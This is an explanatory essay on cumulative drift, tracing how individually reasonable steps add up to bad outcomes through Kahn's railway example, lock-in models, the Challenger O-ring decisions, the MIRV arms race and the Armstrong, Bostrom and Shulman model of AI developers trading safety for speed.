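# Cumulative drift in AI development: how individually rational steps can produce collectively unacceptable trajectories

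## How small, reasonable steps can add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen

Cumulative drift is a series of individually defensible steps whose combined result fails the standard that the people taking them held at the start. The idea comes from economics and the study of accidents, and is now used in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of AI companies decide, one model at a time, how long to test a system, when to release it and which of their earlier promises still make sense. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they may lead to an outcome the same companies would have rejected at the start.

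The economist Alfred Kahn gave the problem its best-known name in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only transport that ran reliably in all seasons and all weather. People went by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train when they had to. Fares brought in too little to keep the line going, and the railway shut it down in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

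None of them had done anything unreasonable. One car trip made no noticeable difference to the railway's survival, so there was no point in taking the slow train to save it. But the company had to make one large decision, and it did so by adding up thousands of small ones that had been about something else. Kahn observed that a person who picks x over y also casts "a vote for eliminating the possibility thereafter of choosing y." A hundred consumers may each pick x even though, if asked, they would have voted against a world in which only x remains.

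Kahn also proposed a test in which each resident would ask himself how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledges came to more than people were actually spending on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn believed his own pledge would have been higher than his spending, but nobody collected any pledges. The only evidence is his introspection and the commuters' complaints, and people sometimes mourn a service they would not have paid for. The general method of asking the people concerned, before the first step, whether they accept the whole outcome is more useful than Kahn's conclusion about Ithaca.

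### Whose standard counts

Whether a trajectory is "unacceptable" depends on who is judging. The definition above uses the actors' own earlier standard, which is what they said, or would have said, when they set out. This is practical because organizations often write their standards down, so an observer can compare the document with the result without claiming to know better than the people involved.

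It also has a gap, because an actor that starts with a low standard, or with none, cannot fail it. And the people who take the steps may not be the ones who live with the result. The ecologist William Odum, who applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982, gave the example of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts to other uses. The owners may have got exactly what they wanted. Odum argued that the public might well have supported preserving the marshes if anyone had asked.

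In a case like that, the relevant standard is that of the people affected. Their standard is harder to apply, because they seldom write it down and will not all agree on it. But the actors' own standard is too narrow when other people bear the risk and have no part in the decisions.

Four mechanisms can produce drift. They often occur together, but they work differently and call for different remedies.

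### Harm that falls on someone else

In a hypothetical example, two firms are about to launch rival products, and each can test its product fully or cut the testing short. If both test fully, each earns 3. A firm that cuts testing short gains 1 by reaching the market earlier and costs its rival 3 in lost customers. Each cell below lists Firm 1's earnings first and Firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 tests fully | Firm 2 cuts testing |
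|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm 1 cuts testing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 tests fully, Firm 1 does better by cutting testing, earning 4 instead of 3. If Firm 2 cuts testing, Firm 1 still does better by cutting, earning 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to Firm 2, so both cut testing and earn 1 each, when each could have earned 3. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes rational agents together producing outcomes that none of them wants, and this game, the prisoner's dilemma, is the standard example.

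The problem arises because the firm that cuts does not bear the loss of 3 it causes its rival. If it had to compensate its rival, cutting would leave it 2 worse off, and neither firm would do it.

The game so far has only one move, so it can show a bad outcome but not drift. Drift appears when the firms cut testing one week at a time, with the same gain and cost for each week. Each round in which both firms cut a week leaves each of them 2 worse off. After ten rounds each is down 20, yet neither would have gained in any round by holding back alone. This is a race dynamic, in which each actor takes more risk than it would without rivals because it fears falling behind. Formal models of AI races build on the same structure.

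Repeated interaction offers a way out, because a firm that expects to meet its rival again can match the rival's cuts or restraint, provided it can see what the rival did. But the table leaves out the customers. An agreement between two firms may solve their problem and do nothing for the people who use a badly tested product.

### Choices that close off other choices

A process is path dependent when its later options and outcomes depend on the order of earlier choices. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses railway gauge, the width of the track, as an example. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it. Builders of connecting lines used the same gauge so that trains could run through. Over half of the world's railway routes now have that gauge, although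 most engineers have preferred a broader one.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this sort of history in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two competing technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Each adopter's benefit depends on how many people have already adopted the same technology.

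| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. The second finds A slightly improved and B unchanged, and takes A too, as does everyone after that. By the time A has 90 adopters, its payoff is 19, while the payoff from B, which nobody has tried, is still 4.

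Yet B is the better technology for a large group. After 30 adoptions each, their payoffs are equal, and beyond that B's is higher. If payoffs rise evenly between the table's columns, the total payoff is higher with everyone taking B than with everyone taking A once there are more than 61 adopters. A hundred adopters would get 1,885 from B and only 1,495 from A. But the first thirty would have had to give up a total of 93 by choosing B, and no one in the model has a reason to accept that loss.

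Reversing the path also gets more expensive with each adoption, and the path is locked in once reversing it costs more than any single actor is willing to pay. At the start, a payment of a little over 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to take B. After 90 adoptions of A, it would take more than 15 to persuade the next one. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concluded that a small tax or subsidy has no effect here, because a newcomer will not switch until someone closes the whole gap between A and B.

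All the adopters in this table are alike, so A wins every time. Chance matters in another version of the model, where two groups have opposite tastes. Each group gets 2 more from its favorite technology, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once one technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, even people who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it. Which technology gets that lead depends on who happens to choose first.

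Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, questioned whether such traps are common, because anyone who can read the table can make money from it. An owner of B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss from later ones. The trap therefore requires somebody to know that B is better and yet fail to profit from knowing it, which they considered a very restrictive condition. Puffert answers that the payoffs of new technologies are usually unknown to suppliers as well as buyers, and that lock-in may come before anyone has learned them. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is strongest where someone owns the better option and can see that it is better, and much weaker where the better option is something like a longer testing period, which no one can own and sell.

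### A baseline that moves

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had not expected any hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found one eroded by .053 inch. The shuttle had returned safely, and flights continued after engineers studied the damage. By March 1984, NASA and Thiokol considered some erosion acceptable, because Thiokol had calculated that it could reach .090 inch at most and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with .095 inch gone. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint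 lost .171 inch and never sealed. The backup ring was also damaged but held, and flights continued.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a rule becomes accepted because no disaster has followed it yet. The baseline shifted because at each review the engineers and managers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, and hardly anyone went back to the original expectation of no damage.

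Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes three patterns that also made the warnings hard to interpret at the time. A clean flight would follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage was so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Other damage became so frequent that it looked like normal operation.

### Small risks that accumulate

Suppose a company takes fifty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance that all fifty go safely is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one accident. With sixty-nine steps, the chance of at least one passes 50%.

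This can happen without a rival and without anyone lowering a standard. The manager who approves the fiftieth step faces the same 1% as the manager who approved the first. Only someone asked at the start to approve the whole program would have faced the 39%. That person might have said yes, since the benefits of fifty steps add up too, but if they would have said no, the outcome is drift.

The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. It is only 1% if all fifty steps share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, and 50% if no two of the accidents could ever happen together. The risk of each step may also grow, because each safe step can encourage people to accept a little more risk on the next. If it rises evenly from 1% to 2% over the fifty steps, the total is about 53%.

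A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* disaster. If the true risk of a loss had been 1% per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been about 79%. At 4% per flight it would still have been about 38%, so NASA could not tell from those flights alone whether the risk was 1% or 4%.

### The objection that revising a standard is learning

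People set their first standards when they know least. Some of those standards turn out to be too strict or aimed at the wrong danger, and an organization that kept every one of them would be refusing to learn. On this view, what critics call "drift" is just learning from experience. The same dispute arises whenever an AI company revises its safety policy.

NASA's engineers could have said as much in 1984. They had a calculation, a laboratory test and a string of safe flights. They could also cite the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had flown over a thousand similar joints, each with a single O-ring, without a failure. Vaughan expected the archives to show "a typical case of misconduct," she said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but she found that the agency had consistently followed its own decision procedure. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette',"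 she says in a quotation in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The engineering analysis and the successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

NASA also could not have grounded the shuttle for every surprise. It was an experimental vehicle, and some part of it behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so stopping each time would have ended the program. NASA did halt flights for problems that looked like a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine.

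Liebowitz and Margolis sharpen the objection by dividing paths into three groups. Some depend on early accidents but do no harm. Others turn out badly in a way that no one could have known when choosing them. In the third group, someone knew, or could have known, of a better and feasible alternative, but the actors did not take it. They argue that only the third group contains real errors. A result that the actors would have rejected at the start may therefore be no one's mistake.

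The objection is right that a changed standard proves nothing by itself, but that doesn't mean every change was learning. People in the middle of a drift will sincerely describe what they are doing as learning, so telling drift from learning takes evidence from outside their own account.

### Four questions for telling drift from learning

An observer can ask four things about any change to a standard:

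- Did the actors fix the standard in advance?
- Did they loosen it just when it became binding, that is, when it was about to stop them from doing something they wanted to do?
- Did new evidence support the change?
- Can they reverse it?

Suppose engineers open a new bridge with a limit of 10 tonnes and announce that they will raise it to 20 if a load test goes well. The test goes well, and they raise the limit. This is clearly learning, because they said beforehand what would change their minds, they weren't trying to let a particular truck cross, the test bears directly on whether the bridge can carry the weight, and they can restore the old limit tomorrow.

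The O-rings are a harder case, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident collected enough detail about them for us to try the questions.

Under NASA requirements dated June 30, 1977, most shuttle systems had to be at least "fail-safe," meaning that the vehicle could still end the mission successfully after a failure in the system. For the booster joint, this meant a backup ring that worked. NASA fixed that rule in advance, whereas engineers worked out the .090-inch limit on erosion only after they had seen rings erode.

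**NASA loosened the rule when it became binding.** In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, formally reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup, which meant it now broke the 1977 rule. NASA waived the rule for the joint on March 28, 1983, and the next shuttle flew on April 4. Two officials told Commission interviewers that NASA granted the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied that it was connected to the flight.

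The pattern returned in 1985, when the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded to the .171-inch erosion by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal notice that a problem had to be dealt with before flight. He then waived it for each of the seven flights that followed, the last of which was *Challenger*'s.

The new evidence was mixed, but on balance it did not support relaxing the rule. The laboratory test at .095 inch did support tolerating some erosion. But tests in May 1982 had helped convince Marshall's managers that the backup ring stopped working as a seal once pressure bent the joint open. NASA relaxed the rule even though it had learned that the joint was less safe than it had believed. The erosion of April 1985 then went well past .090 inch, which the engineers had calculated as the maximum for a ring that seals. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission,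 suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints "should be suspect." Mulloy replied that the leak check on the failed joint had used too low a pressure, and that later checks used a higher one. But the higher pressure also tended to blow holes in the protective putty, and after NASA adopted it for the main booster joints, over half of the missions had gas leaks or erosion there.

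The waiver was formally **reversible**, since NASA could have withdrawn it before any launch, but the result of a wrong decision to fly was not. Each flight also made withdrawal more awkward, because grounding the shuttle would have meant admitting that the previous flights should not have gone. Several of the permanent fixes that Thiokol's engineers proposed in August 1985 needed years of work.

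Judged by these questions, the O-ring decisions were mostly drift, with some real learning mixed in. The answers do not add up to a score. Evidence should count the most, because a change with good evidence behind it is learning even if the timing looks bad. Timing alone is a weak sign of drift, because people tend to examine a rule closely only when it gets in their way, and that is also when they find its real faults. It becomes a stronger sign when the same rule is relaxed several times in a row. Reversibility is less useful for judging whether a change was drift than for judging how much harm it will do if it was.

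Asking whether the standard was fixed in advance can miss a tolerance that was there from the start, as NASA's other shuttle disaster shows. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had assumed from the design stage that the shuttle's heat tiles would suffer some damage and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged the tiles on the first mission, the agency treated it as a maintenance issue. Vaughan notes that the foam problem, unlike the O-ring problem, left no trail of worried memos. Without a strict early standard on paper, people inside NASA had nothing to compare the damage with.

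The answers also depend on who asks the questions. NASA held a formal, adversarial review, open to all, before every launch, and reviewers repeatedly approved both the O-rings and the foam. They relied on the project engineers for information, so they mostly ratified what those engineers had already accepted. Vaughan suggests bringing in trained outside observers who stay long enough to understand the organization, and replacing them every year before they too come to find everything normal. She adds that NASA already had outside experts and habitually disregarded their advice.

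## Multiple-warhead missiles: an arms race that was only partly stopped

The O-ring decisions involved one agency and its contractor. In an arms race, each side also has a rival and must guess what that rival will build years from now. Cold War multiple-warhead missiles are a useful case because much of the American record is now public, including memos from officials who warned about the outcome while there was still time to avoid it.

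A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several nuclear warheads and sends them to separate targets. Time's *Busload of Megatons* described the system as a kind of space bus that releases warheads above the atmosphere. The Minuteman III, the first American missile to use MIRVs, carried up to three warheads, each under one megaton, and chaff to confuse enemy radar.

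### Why the United States built them

MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads. By 1968 the United States had stopped adding land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and held the total at 1,054. Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that MIRVs made it possible to double or triple the number of warheads at the existing sites.

Multiple warheads also offset Soviet missile defenses. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. If each incoming missile releases three warheads, the defender needs at least three interceptors to stop it, and a large attack can exhaust the supply. President Lyndon Johnson authorized the MIRV program in January 1965, partly as a hedge against such defenses. The Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow in the summer of 1966. *MIRV* (1976), an official history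 of the Minuteman program, likewise cites the need to get through defenses and cover a growing list of targets.

The 1965 decision is hard to fault, because a president who waited for the Soviet defense to be finished would have had no way to counter it for years, and developing the weapon did not commit anyone to deploying it.

### From the first test to Soviet deployment

In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, insisted that only on-site inspections could verify it. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban, but as they prepared for talks with Moscow, they kept quiet about it to avoid a fight with the military. The Air Force launched the first Minuteman III on August 16, 1968, according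 to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch* (2018). Days later, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start.

By June 1969, the Air Force had flown seven Minuteman tests with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year. Senator Edward Brooke had called for a moratorium in April, but Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that it would limit his options. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then proposed "Stop Where We Are," a freeze on missile launchers and a ban on both MIRVs and ABM systems. He warned that if a treaty left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Nixon forbade him to put the proposal to the Soviets.

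The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and neither delegation raised MIRVs. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each side exempted the activity it still needed, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had not begun. The American tests ended that June. The same year, according to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force began replacing single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs at Minot, North Dakota.

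The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads. By Kieninger's figures, it allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and 740 submarine missiles, and the United States 1,054 and 656. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, reassured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 Soviet ones.

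That lead depended on the Soviets not having MIRVs, which they began testing in the summer of 1973 and deploying in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM force. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs on each side. The US ceiling was only about 10% below what the Pentagon already planned. A speaker quoted in *The SALT Process* put the growth on both sides since 1972 at about 3,000 warheads.

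### Why both sides ended up worse off

In June 1972, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive advantage by putting "a premium on striking first." This fairly describes the standard American officials held, and putting multiple warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles violated it.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is fired at. The table compares a first strike with one warhead per missile to a first strike with three per missile.

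| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Missiles the attacker fires** | 1,000 | 667 |
| **Warheads per enemy silo** | 1 | 2 |
| **Enemy missiles destroyed** | 800 | 960 |
| **Enemy missiles left** | 200 | 40 |
| **Attacker's missiles left** | 0 | 333 |

With single warheads, the attacker can never destroy more missiles than it fires, and after using its whole force it still faces 200 missiles. With three warheads per missile, it can send two to every silo, so a silo survives only if both fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The attacker is left with 333 missiles against 40. Because the two countries started out equal, each has this option and knows the other does too. In a crisis, both would have a reason to fire first.

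Whether an attacker destroys more missiles than it uses depends on the accuracy of its warheads. If each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying a silo, a missile that sends one warhead to each of *m* silos destroys *m* × *p* enemy missiles on average. The attacker gains only if that number is above 1, so with three warheads per missile, *p* must be higher than one in three.

The example also leaves out submarines and bombers, which could have retaliated even if every silo had been lost, so the real danger was smaller than 333 against 40 suggests. The analyst Pavel Podvig later titled a study of the Soviet buildup *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. But officials at the time had to plan for the accuracy they thought the other side might achieve.

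Some of them predicted the arms race that would follow. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memo, Spiers (1970) noted that the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry seven times the payload of a Minuteman. He projected that without a ban, the Soviet Union could have up to 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them able to destroy hardened targets such as silos. The United States planned to have more than 7,000 by 1976. Spiers expected each side to then build more as insurance against the other, at high cost and "with no gain in security."

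### Why flight testing was the point of lock-in

American satellites could count Soviet silos, and satellites and radar could observe missile tests. But once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell whether it held one warhead or several. Spiers concluded that a ban on deployment alone would need random inspections of the warheads, which the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. A ban on flight tests could be checked from a distance, and it would have been enough as long as neither side had tested the weapon sufficiently to rely on it.

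Each American test made that solution less useful. By March 1970, Spiers thought that the United States could stop testing and still deploy MIRVs with confidence. A test ban would then have barely constrained the Americans while keeping the Soviets permanently behind. The alternative was for the United States to give up a working weapon without being able to confirm that the Soviets had none. This was lock-in in the sense used in the previous section, because neither government would accept the sacrifice that going back required.

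The deadline was publicly known by 1969. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on multiple-warhead missiles that July and August, and its report has a section on the "point of no return." The gap between what outsiders can count and what they need to know also matters for the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI.

### Kissinger's regret

On December 3, 1974, shortly after the Vladivostok summit, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought more in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world." Michael Krepon quotes the remark in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and considers it the closest Kissinger came to second-guessing his record on arms control. In 1979, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "we would both be better off" if the United States and the Soviet Union could have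 avoided developing MIRVs.

The documents suggest that lack of thought was not the main problem. In June 1969 Kissinger's aide Lawrence Lynn sent him a calculation in which 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force. Kissinger explained the same danger to Nixon in a memo of July 13, 1970. By 1973 he was asking the Soviets to give up MIRVs on their ICBMs while the United States kept its own, a position he privately called "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

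In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a March 1983 essay in Time, Kissinger wrote that he went ahead because MIRVs were the only funded offensive program that could counter the rapid Soviet buildup, because he doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future, and because the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. The buildup was real, and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* records that Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. His doubt about accuracy was also reasonable, given how much depends on *p*, though Lynn's calculation should have made him less confident in it.

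The claim about hints is much weaker. Nixon had denied his own delegation the authority to explore Soviet views on MIRVs. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that Kissinger joked with him about how smart it was to suggest banning something the Americans had and the Soviets did not. According to Kieninger, Kissinger added on-site inspections to the 1970 offer to make sure the Soviets would reject it.

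So the steps from 1965 to 1968 look like drift, but the decisions of 1969 and 1970 look more like a deliberate gamble that the United States would stay ahead. Its lead was short because Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviets could follow.

### Whether a ban was ever attainable

Kissinger believed that the Soviet leadership was not ready to accept a MIRV ban. Some historians doubt that a ban was ever attainable, and considerable evidence supports them. The Soviets rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 because they were behind, and Premier Aleksey Kosygin kept changing the subject when Johnson pressed him for arms talks in 1967. The Soviets' own 1970 proposal protected their right to test. A test ban would have required the Soviets to accept permanently that the United States had flown a weapon they had not. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon opposed a ban,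 and a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate.

Other evidence suggests that a ban might have been possible. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for a suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. A participant in the talks told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. He said Kissinger "wasn't sure enough to let us try." Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique opportunity but concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal.

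The doubters are probably right about the period after the summer of 1970. Whether they are right about 1969 is an open question, mainly because Nixon did not let anyone ask it, although asking would have had little downside.

### The race that the ABM Treaty did stop

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty at the same summit as SALT I. It allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty stayed in force for thirty years. In 1970 Spiers had estimated that, without limits, the Soviet force could grow to as many as 2,100 ABM launchers by about 1980; the United States was planning 879.

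One reason the treaty worked is that it came early. The Soviets had almost completed 64 launchers around Moscow but had started no other deployments. Another is that missile defenses are hard to hide. A nationwide system needs many large radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. Spiers recommended limiting the radars as well as the interceptors, because a country with enough radars could secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. The limits on radars proved useful in 1983, when American intelligence found a large radar that the Soviets were building near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

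Both sides also had reasons to want a limit. The Soviets hoped to avoid an expensive race in defenses. They formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone in December 1970, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Nixon wanted his own system, Safeguard, but it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office expected critics to complain of a "useless Washington defense that no one wants."

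MIRVs had more determined supporters, and that mattered as much as verification. A ban on MIRV tests could have been verified in 1969 too, but the United States did not propose one. Being able to check compliance makes it possible to stop an arms race, but governments must also want to stop it.

The treaty also removed one of the main reasons for having MIRVs, since there was now hardly any defense for them to get through. The Pentagon had anticipated this. In July 1970 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept an ABM system around Moscow. The United States continued the program after 1972, citing the size of the Soviet missile force as the reason.

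### From START II to the end of New START

In his Time essay, Kissinger argued that the only adequate solution was to eliminate multiple warheads within a fixed period, perhaps ten years. Ten years later Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament approved it only in 2000 and made it conditional on the ABM Treaty remaining in force. The next Bush administration wanted a national missile defense and, as the National Security Archive noted in 2001, was determined to get rid of the ABM Treaty's strict limits. The United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002. A day later Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

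The United States later reduced its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, while Russia kept MIRVs on its land-based missiles. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Soviet leaders had refused that kind of inspection in 1970, so what can be verified depends on politics as well as technology.

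States can also withdraw access. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that Moscow had suspended all sharing of information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted that this left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

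In July a Russian envoy blamed Washington for the lapse, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The United States and Russia finished testing MIRVs decades ago, so they can put more warheads on existing missiles without new flight tests that would warn the other side. Negotiators did not face this problem in 1969, and any new limit will have to deal with it.

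## Race models and an experiment with human players

Nobody can rerun the missile race with friendlier rivals or better intelligence to see what would have changed. Formal models allow that kind of comparison, though they leave out almost everything else about a race. The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

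### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

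A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is small, the teams are closely matched, so a small cut in safety can be enough to win.

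### How two teams reach a 50% chance of disaster

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong, so each expects a payoff of 0.5.

If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its system works 90% of the time, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The rival's payoff falls to about 0.41, but it can raise that to 0.45 by making the same cut. The table repeats the comparison each time the rival has caught up.

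| Safety level of both teams | Each team's expected payoff | Payoff to a team that alone cuts another 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.298 |

At 0.6, another cut of that size no longer pays. Smaller cuts still do, until both teams reach 0.5.

The general formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety from *s* by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the gain is ε*es*/µ. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now less safe by ε, so the loss is ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(2*e*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices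 in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

When µ and *e* are both 1, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be with complete safety. The mathematics gives only the end point, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could get there by a "persistent ratchet effect," each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut, which would be a very pure form of cumulative drift.

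### More teams, more enmity, more information

With *n* teams, the equilibrium becomes *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ and *e* stay at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Cutting safety hurts a team only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so each has less to lose by cutting safety.

Enmity has a similarly large effect. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.75 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. At 0.5 the chance is zero, because the teams no longer care enough about who wins.

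The most surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster with two teams, according to the model's formulas:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **µ = 4, *e* = 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **µ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

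In every row, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own or the other's capability. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by trading safety for speed. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones, and the race is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak.

When both capabilities are known, the size of the lead matters instead. The team behind can overtake only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader therefore cuts its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk, which happens when its safety equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Two strong teams can be in this position as easily as two weak ones, so for large µ, full information is the most dangerous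 case. With less enmity, it can be safer than private information, because the team behind has less reason to overtake and the leader can stop cutting safety sooner.

Adding teams can even reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

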